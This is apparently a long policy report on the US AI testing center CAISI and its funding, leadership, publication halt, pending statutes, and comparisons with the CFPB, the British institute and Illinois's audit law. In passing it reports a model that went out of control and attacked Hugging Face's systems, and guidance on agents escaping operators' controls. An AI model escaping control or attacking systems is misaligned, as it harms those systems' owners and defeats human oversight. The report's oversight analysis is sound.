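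The announcement gave the center the central task of serving as industry's main government contact for testing, but Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already given the institute almost exactly that role. Testing also expanded. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, and announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of. NIST had also renegotiated the older agreements to match the new priorities.

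In late May 2026, after renaming the institute, NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and described the consortium's aims as innovation and adoption. The consortium still worked on safety. Two of its six new task groups dealt with risks and impacts and with chemical and biological security. By October another group was working on the monitoring and containment of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

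### Ten million dollars a year

The center's funding stayed at $10 million a year through these changes, from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's own budget varied widely over the same period.

| Fiscal year | President's request for NIST | Enacted for NIST | The institute or CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
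| 2024 | About $1.6 billion | $1.46 billion | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | About $1.5 billion | $1.157 billion | $10 million |
| 2026 | About $0.83 billion | $1.847 billion | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $0.854 billion | — | $27 million requested |

"Up to $10 million" is a ceiling, so the department could lawfully have spent less. Biden's last budget asked for nearly $50 million in new money for NIST's AI work, including the institute, but Congress did not provide it. The institute's funding was therefore already flat at $10 million under Biden, who had created it.

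Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIST by about $325 million. Congress refused and gave NIST about $1.184 billion, roughly what it had the year before, plus $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen. The cut proposed for fiscal 2027 is about 28 percent if those projects are left out, and more than half of that comes from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the cut at 54 percent because it counts the one-time money as part of NIST's 2026 budget.

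The administration wanted to enlarge only a few parts of NIST, including CAISI. It asked for 34 new posts in AI work and another $16 million for the center, which would bring the center's funding to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase was for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million was for studying frontier models and publishing the evaluations, with an emphasis on free speech and "American values".

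Companies and campaigners lobbied for the center too. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than twenty other organizations, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, urged the House Appropriations Committee to raise NIST's AI funding. According to their letter, that funding was $55 million for fiscal 2026, and CAISI's share was less than a fifth. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee that CAISI could use more resources to recruit experts. A bill to write the center into law was then pending in the House.

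The requested increase had apparently not reached the center after fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, still gave the allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The change of president did not defund the office, but under both administrations Congress gave it too little money for the number of models it was supposed to test.

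### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

In the department's version, as Mitchell reports it, Burns was still completing the paperwork for the job when the department picked someone else, and an official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

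The two accounts differ on whether Burns had really started, but not on the motive, since the department never gave one. The Post's explanation fits the timing and is probably right. The motive matters less for durability than the fact that removal involved almost no procedure. CAISI's director has no removal protection, and the department did not have to state a cause, consult Congress or wait.

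Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation in July without giving a reason, and one of its officials told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*). The department had not said so in April, when its spokesman presented Fall as the next director. Raman, who had been running NIST for less than a month, also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

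Control over the center had meanwhile become less clear. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with the department, according to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center thus had two more supervisors, both from the White House, before the dispute over its published work began.

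### Executive Order 14409 and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a two-part testing scheme.

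In the classified part, the agencies develop benchmarks of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share the results with developers and researchers where they see fit.

The other part of the order is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The final text rules out using the order to require a licence or any other approval for new models.

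The order does not mention CAISI, which already tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, in a story relayed by Gizmodo, that some officials thought Trump was handing CAISI's existing work to a new group. The division of labor was not wholly new, since Biden had also given classified cyber testing to the NSA. But Biden's memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for industry, while Trump's order sends developers to "the Federal Government".

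According to the same Wall Street Journal report, administration officials, including Cairncross, had also directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Evaluations would continue internally. The concern was that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason to keep some test results secret, because an attacker could use a detailed account of a model's capabilities to decide which model to use, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every report, including those that would only inform customers of a flaw in a product.

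Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026) accepted the case for giving the NSA a role but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd was defending the center on the administration's own terms, but his letter had no obvious effect. By August, according to the Associated Press, others in Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

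#### How complete the halt was

CAISI has still published some work, so the usual summary, that it "stopped publishing", is too strong. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, a week after news of the instruction broke, and CAISI published an assessment of it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the report was out by the time Fall resigned. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. NIST also lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a person carry out a task, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

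The center therefore still publishes guidance, and it published at least one report on a Chinese model after the instruction. But the public has lost the prospect of regular government findings on the strongest American models. CAISI had published few of those before June either. Its best-known reports of the Trump years compared Chinese models with American ones, and most of its 40-odd evaluations never became public.

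In April, the administration asked Congress for $5 million, partly to publish evaluations of frontier models. About two months later, officials told the center to withhold them, so the instruction looks improvised.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not listed as a participant, according to NDTV. That month OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Public worry about AI agents grew over the summer, and by September Trump was personally dealing with the issue.

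The results were a voluntary accord with industry, new terminology and a task force. The heads of leading AI companies signed the accord at the White House in late September. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. No statute or executive order requires these audits, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

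On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official documents other than statutes. NIST complied quickly, and its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows a last edit on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in less than three years. If Congress had named the center in a statute, the president could not have changed its legal name by executive order.

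On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members he named head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public but does not regulate anyone, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out. It has 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, how the government learns of AI incidents, and what role the federal government should play.

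None of the leaders Trump named came from the Commerce Department. Eight days later the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were anonymous and the arrangement was informal, so its details are uncertain, but both accounts describe efforts to have CAISI staff report to the White House.

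Some people think the move could help. Staff closer to the president may get money and attention more easily, and an evaluation has little value if decision-makers never read it. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. If the White House both promotes the AI industry and controls the testers, it will sometimes have a reason to prefer a mild report. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

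### The center on the five tests

The end of Biden's term, May 2026 and December 2026 are useful points of comparison. Fall was in charge in May 2026, just before Executive Order 14409.

| Test | January 2025 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Open, by the department's decision | Open under a second name | Open under a third name |
| Mission | AI safety in general, including individual rights | Security risks, foreign competition, adoption of AI | Much the same, with the NSA leading on cyber capabilities |
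| Money and staff | $10 million | $10 million | No sign of an increase, and further departures |
| Leadership and publication | A director of its own; two evaluations of American models public | A new director after Burns's removal; public reports mainly on Chinese models | An acting director; White House officials restrict publication |
| Effect on companies | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Guidance and internal testing, with little public evidence of effect |

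The center easily passes the test of legal existence, although its legal basis is no firmer than it was in 2023. It partly passes on mission. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers was central to the old institute's work and has continued, but work on individual rights is no longer part of the mission. The center's funding was never strong, but it has not weakened.

CAISI clearly fails the test of leadership and publication, which makes the last test hard to score. NIST says the agreements lead companies to improve their products voluntarily, but it gives no public examples of a developer delaying a release or fixing a fault because of CAISI. The government's strongest known intervention came in June 2026, when it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after concluding that the company had dealt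 with the concerns. The episode shows that federal officials can hold back a frontier model, but it is unclear how far CAISI's tests contributed to the decision.

### Resilient, or alive only in name

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill to make CAISI permanent, takes the more favorable view. He told a hearing early in 2026 that the institute and CAISI had performed "many of the same functions" under both presidents, MeriTalk reported. There was good evidence for this at the time. Although the incoming party associated the office with an executive order it strongly opposed, the office had kept its funding and continued testing unreleased models, which very few observers would have predicted in January 2025. It soon had agreements with three more developers, and the administration asked Congress to more than double its funding.

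Others think the office has been sidelined. The president's June order and Gold Eagle both left it out, and it has no permanent director and no control over what it may publish. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, adds in the La Nación article that if the government encourages the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators, the purpose of government testing is unclear. Private evaluators cannot easily replace government testing, because without a legal mandate the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

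Obernolte's reading was mostly right until May 2026, at least for the security testing, but it has been much less convincing since. The center probably still does much of its old work inside the government, so "survival in name" goes too far, but the public has lost most of its means of checking. An evaluation that only officials read might lead a company to fix a model, but it can't help a hospital decide whether to buy one or voters judge whether the government is paying attention.

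The change of party does not easily explain everything that happened to the institute. The revocation of Biden's order, Kelly's departure and the narrower mission all came within five months of Trump's inauguration and fit the usual pattern of a new president undoing a predecessor's work. But the quick changes of director, the halt in publication, the transfer of cyber testing and the move towards the White House began about fifteen months into the term, under the same president and commerce secretary. By then the administration had already renamed the center and chosen its mission, so it was no longer undoing Biden's work.

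The technology had changed. Once officials believed that models could seriously help with cyberattacks, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House all wanted a say in testing them, and a small office without a statute had no way to defend its role. A Democratic president might also have wanted secrecy, given that Biden had started the classified testing. Studies that measure an agency's risk by which party holds power would almost entirely miss the danger from changes in technology.

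The next president could reverse much of it just as quickly, by appointing a director, lifting the restrictions on publication and sending the staff back to Commerce.

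## Whether statute, funding or independence can protect an oversight body

An oversight body can have three kinds of protection against an unfriendly government. A statute stops a cabinet secretary from closing it. Money from outside the annual spending bills keeps it open when Congress or the president doesn't want to fund it. Removal protection stops the president from dismissing its head without a stated cause. CAISI has none of these, though members of Congress are trying to give it a statute. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police how banks and lenders treat consumers. The CFPB started out with all three protections, and the Trump administration has spent much of its term trying to shrink it.

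### What the two bills would require

The June 2026 text of U.S. Representative Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director's required tasks would include evaluating frontier models from the United States and foreign adversaries, setting up a process for companies to volunteer models for classified or unclassified tests, publishing voluntary standards, and comparing American and foreign progress.

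These duties leave a lot to the director's judgment. The bill sets no number of evaluations, so a handful a year would probably satisfy it. The center defines the "covered frontier systems" it has to evaluate, and a narrow definition would shrink the duty. Companies take part voluntarily. Publishing an evaluation is expressly optional, and the center can't release information a company has supplied without that company's consent.

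The center would have no power to make or enforce rules. The bill also bars every level of government from using information a developer gives the center to regulate that developer's related activities, though regulators could still use the center's test methods. This restriction is in some tension with Obernolte's own case for the center. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him telling a hearing that the center's evaluations are essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators".

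The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice CAISI's present funding but less than the $27 million in Trump's latest budget request. The bill could make the larger sum harder to appropriate, because House members could object to an appropriation above the authorized ceiling. When the House Science Committee considered the bill, Obernolte called the figure insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill also exempts only 15 experts from normal federal pay rules, allowing them to earn up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed lifting that limit on specialist hires but withdrew the proposal. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

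A sunset clause ends the whole arrangement five years after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the center's statute would lapse in December 2031, nearly three years into the next president's term. The commerce secretary could keep the office open after that, but it would lack a statutory basis, as CAISI does today.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the CAISI name that Lutnick chose and focuses more on standards than testing. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions would range from supporting red-team tests to listing occupations that need AI training. The center would have to assess AI systems, but only with public or volunteered information, and it could probably meet that duty without testing an unreleased American model.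 The section that creates the center does not give it its own director, a sum of money or an expiry date.

The White House has not opposed writing CAISI into law. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios called doing so an important part of the administration's AI agenda and urged CAISI to concentrate on standards. The Senate text is closer to that preference than the House text.

#### Where the bills stand

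Sponsors from both parties reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that an earlier version passed committee by voice vote in 2024 but never became law.

The House bill began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which might have had to pass through eight committees. Obernolte and his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte said they could be recombined for a vote in December. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the package, including the original draft's $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's report *Республиканцы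 в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Bills that have not become law by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. Combining them also carries a risk. Almost nobody in Congress objects to a statute for CAISI, but the package would also preempt state AI laws, which is its most contested part, so the center's future could depend on that dispute. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that lawmakers in the next Congress will ask how the center's mission has changed and whether it still has the staff and independence to do its job.

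### How CAISI would have fared under either bill

The table compares the provisions of one of these texts, as if it had been in force since January 2025, with what the administration did to the center over the next two years.

| What happened | Under the House bill | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes of name | Congress would have had to agree | Congress would have had to agree |
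| Individual rights left out of the mission | Lawful | Lawful |
| Funding flat at $10 million | Lawful | Lawful |
| A director replaced within days, then a vacancy | Lawful, since the director has no fixed term or removal protection | Lawful, since the section provides for no director |
| Classified cyber testing given to the NSA | Lawful | Lawful, but companies' confidential material would have stayed with the center |
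| Public reports on models paused | Lawful, since publication is optional | Lawful |
| Staff reporting to the White House | The center would have had to stay in NIST, but informal reporting could have gone ahead | The same |

Either statute would have fixed the center's name and its place in NIST, but left nearly everything else to the people who made the changes. The main benefit would have been protection against closure. Nobody attempted to close the center, but the next administration may, so that protection is still worth having.

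Two less prominent clauses in the House bill might have done more. One entitles the director to a place in any White House process on AI policy and lets the director send findings straight to the National Security Council. If Trump had followed it, CAISI would probably have had a seat in the Gold Eagle initiative and the Super Intelligence Force. But it is hard to imagine who could sue a president for leaving an official out of a meeting. The other clause requires a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that threaten national security. Officials who paused the public reports would still have had to send this one to Congress.

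The Senate bill's confidentiality rule could also have slowed the shift towards the White House. It allows only the company and the center to access the company's confidential material, so testers who moved to another office would have had to leave that material behind.

Stronger statutory text would not be hard to write. It could require a public summary of every evaluation within 90 days, unless the director certified in writing that publication would endanger security. An administration that disliked this duty might not carry it out, and the best evidence on whether it would comes from consumer finance.

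### A bureau with its own statute and its own money

Congress designed the CFPB to withstand its opponents. The Dodd-Frank Act lists what the bureau must do, down to running a toll-free telephone number for complaints. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must give the bureau whatever amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The president could originally dismiss the director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, so a new president can now replace the director at once.

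#### The attempt to cut the staff

Soon after Trump returned to office, the administration halted work across the bureau, dismissed probationary employees and tried to lay off about 90 percent of the staff, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington blocked the layoffs.

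In August 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court overturned Jackson's order. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the panel ruled that most of the union's claims belonged in the separate system for federal employment disputes and that the rest did not challenge a final decision that a court could review. The second reason is a concern for any office that relies on a statute for protection, because officials can dismantle an agency in many small steps without ever announcing a final decision to close it.

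The full appeals court agreed in December to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's ruling. On 19 June 2026 it refused to let the bureau start a smaller round of cuts immediately and sent the new plan back to Jackson (Orrick, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay*, 2026). In July the bureau and the union agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and the judge approved the agreement (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

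The bureau's deputy director had set out the smaller plan in March in a memo to the acting director, Russell Vought (Gradler, 2026, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*).

| Division | Authorized posts, fiscal 2025 | Staff in March 2026 | Staff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of companies | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Consumer complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
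| Legal | 87 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

Gradler went through the duties that Dodd-Frank imposes on each office and estimated the fewest people who could perform them. The legally required office for the inclusion of women and minorities had 14 employees. Gradler thought that one person could do its statutory work and recommended keeping two "for cushion". The divisions that examine and sue companies would lose most, because the law gives the bureau wide discretion over how many it examines or sues. The complaints service, whose tasks the law spells out, would keep about 70 percent of its staff.

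H.R. 9363 would be open to the same treatment. A hostile director could cut the staff to the minimum needed to evaluate one American model and one Chinese model a year, publish a standard and write a report. An AI testing statute would hold up better if it specified how much testing the center must do, for instance by requiring it to test every model above a certain level of capability, though a fixed measure of capability would soon become outdated.

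KUOW reported when the panel ruled in August 2025 that employees still had their jobs but apparently had less to do, because the bureau had dropped cases and given other enforcement a lower priority. Jackson's order could stop Vought from dismissing lawyers, but Vought still largely decided which companies to sue.

#### The attempt to stop the money

In November 2025 the bureau's leadership announced that it would stop requesting money from the Federal Reserve. The statute pays the bureau out of the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that this meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was then paying more interest than it took in, so under that reading it had no earnings and Vought could not lawfully request any money.

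Three federal judges rejected the argument and held that "earnings" means revenue before expenses: Jackson in December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026 and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, Aiken reasoned that the government's reading subtracted interest but no other expense, and that it would have made the bureau's income rise and fall with interest rates when Congress had wanted to give it a dependable source of money. She also held that the director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs.

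By then Vought had already requested funding, under protest, because of the earlier rulings, and the Federal Reserve was profitable again. Aiken decided the case anyway because the dispute could return if the Federal Reserve lost money again. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) notes that hers was also the first of the three rulings to rest partly on the Constitution. She found that an official who blocks a funding route that Congress created is trying to exercise Congress's power over spending.

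*Attorney General Rayfield Wins Court Order* (Duncan, 2026) announced the decision on behalf of Oregon, which led a coalition of states in the case. The phrase "court order" slightly overstates the ruling. According to the National Law Review, Aiken cancelled Vought's refusal and declared it unlawful but declined to issue an injunction because the fiscal year was almost over. The bureau has not appealed any of the three rulings. Vought has since left the post, and a caretaker is running the bureau until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Bruce Johnson. Confirming Johnson would also end the freeze on layoffs.

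#### What the protections achieved

Independent funding protected the bureau from the president but not from Congress. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's transfers from the Federal Reserve from 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 percent, or $466.8 million for fiscal 2026. The bureau's budget the year before was $806.4 million. Republicans passed the cut in a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the 60-vote rule that makes the bureau hard to abolish did not protect its funding. Gradler then cited the lower cap in the memo as a reason for the layoffs.

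The other weakness is that the director decides how much money is reasonably necessary. The courts have ruled that a director cannot use the Federal Reserve's losses as grounds for requesting no money. But they have not set an amount, and a director who plans to employ 556 people will request less than one who plans to employ 1,723. An AI office funded by fees from developers would face the same two problems, because Congress could lower the fees and the director could choose not to spend the money.

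Even so, the statute and the funding made a large difference. The administration wanted to remove 90% of the CFPB's staff in early 2025, but more than a year later the bureau still employed 1,174 people. A new director could tell them to resume enforcement immediately. If the CFPB had been set up by a cabinet secretary and funded by a $10 million annual appropriation, the judges would have had very little law to apply.

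The bureau also had people with a reason to sue to protect it. Its union represents more than a thousand employees, and state governments use its complaint data, which covered about 3 million complaints in 2024. CAISI's staff is much smaller, and few people could show a court that the lack of an evaluation had harmed them. An AI statute could partly solve this by giving states or customers a right to the evaluation results.

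### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection is meant to let an official report unwelcome findings without being fired. For 90 years Congress relied on it when creating independent commissions. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms and whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit as constitutional in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

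In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not allege any of the statute's causes for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

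Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone and that anyone who exercises part of it acts on the president's behalf, so the president must be free to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The ruling followed two earlier decisions in which the Court struck down protections against removal, in 2010 at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, and in 2020 at the CFPB.

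On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. It left open whether judges on specialist bodies such as the Tax Court are also protected. But it showed no sign of protecting ordinary commissions, and in October it declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board. National Law Review's *End of the Line* advises employers to expect faster policy reversals after elections, because presidents no longer have to wait for members' terms to end.

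How far the law can protect an AI oversight body's leaders from dismissal depends on the body's powers. If it could license developers, fine them or issue binding rules, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The same would presumably apply to the head of an office that licenses private auditors, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

A body that only tests models and reports on them has a better argument for independence. Roberts noted that some offices hold no executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress make laws. A testing office that answered to Congress might qualify. CAISI probably would not, because it is part of an executive department, under the commerce secretary.

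Congress might be able to protect CAISI's director from removal on different grounds. The secretary appoints the director, who would therefore probably count as an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a more senior appointee. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of such officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), *Slaughter* did not settle whether those precedents still hold, though its reasoning puts them in doubt. Neither of the bills in Congress would test them, since neither protects the head of the center from removal.

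*Slaughter* also makes it riskier to give an AI regulator strong powers. When the Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it normally deletes the rule and leaves the rest of the statute in force. Legislators who agreed to a powerful AI agency because its leaders would be independent could see it lose that independence a few years later but keep its powers. Congress would have to pass another statute to take the powers back, and the president could veto it.

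The Congressional Research Service lists substitutes that Congress can still use: Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, a quorum (a minimum number of members present before a commission acts), or a supermajority vote that forces the president's party to win over a member of the minority. These can stop a captured agency from doing harm, but they can't make it do its work. A president who wanted no AI testing could prevent it by leaving a commission's seats empty, because the commission couldn't act without a quorum. For a body whose value lies in regular evaluations, a duty to publish on a fixed timetable would be more useful than a quorum rule.

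### The British institute, which had no statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as its American counterpart, and also set it up inside a department without legislation. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of July 2024. In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

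The institute appears to have kept its function. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, try to break the safeguards that companies put on them, and study whether models could escape human control. They still publish results on leading American models. The institute's annual budget is roughly $80 million, judging by the comparison with CAISI in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

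So an oversight body can survive a single change of government without a statute. Cross-party support may explain why the British institute did. Labour had not campaigned against it, and Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, which went further than anything Sunak had proposed. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned against the executive order that he associated with AI safety. The British institute has not yet worked under a government that came to power promising to undo its work.

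The institute has also been useful to the security services as a source of expertise on AI. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute, so the intelligence agencies had a stake in it before the change of government. A minister who wanted to close it to save money would have had to justify the closure to them.

CAISI's experience suggests that being useful to security agencies isn't enough to protect an office. US security agencies took over part of CAISI's testing, although their British counterparts supported the testing done by Britain's institute.

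Cross-party support therefore seems to better explain why the institute survived, while its usefulness to security agencies seems to better explain its new name and narrower mission. Britain dropped "safety" from the name four months before Lutnick did, under the party that had promised more regulation, so it is hard to blame the American renaming entirely on partisan hostility. This evidence comes from only one country and one election, so it isn't conclusive. The larger British budget may also have helped the institute survive, since any government has more reason to keep an office that can recruit good researchers.

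A statute would protect a British institute less than an American one. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal an act of Parliament without opposition votes, and no separately elected president can veto the repeal. A British institute therefore depends more on support across parties. In the United States that support already exists in Congress, where the House committee voted unanimously for CAISI's bill, but the officials who paused CAISI's reports and replaced its director answer to the president.

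## State laws that require private audits, and what keeps them in force

Illinois enacted the first audit mandate for frontier developers in July 2026. California and Virginia passed related measures the same year, but neither state requires companies to be audited. The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028, so no mandated audit of a frontier developer has yet taken place. For now, any argument that such laws will last has to rest on their wording and the politics that produced them.

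### What the Illinois act requires

The act deals only with catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover bias, false information or most other everyday harms from AI.

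Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models mainly have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights.

| Duty | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| File ownership and contact details with the state, and pay fees | Large developers | 2027 |
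| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 2027 |
| Allow staff to report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |

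*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also gives 2028 as the starting date for the framework and the audit. The statute sets no later date for the other duties, so they begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The framework is the company's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. It can weaken both later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then check the company against the weaker framework.

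#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers one section of the act, which contains the framework, the reports on new models, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents on time or treated whistleblowers properly, because those rules are in other sections. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit more broadly than the act does, as covering the act's obligations in general.

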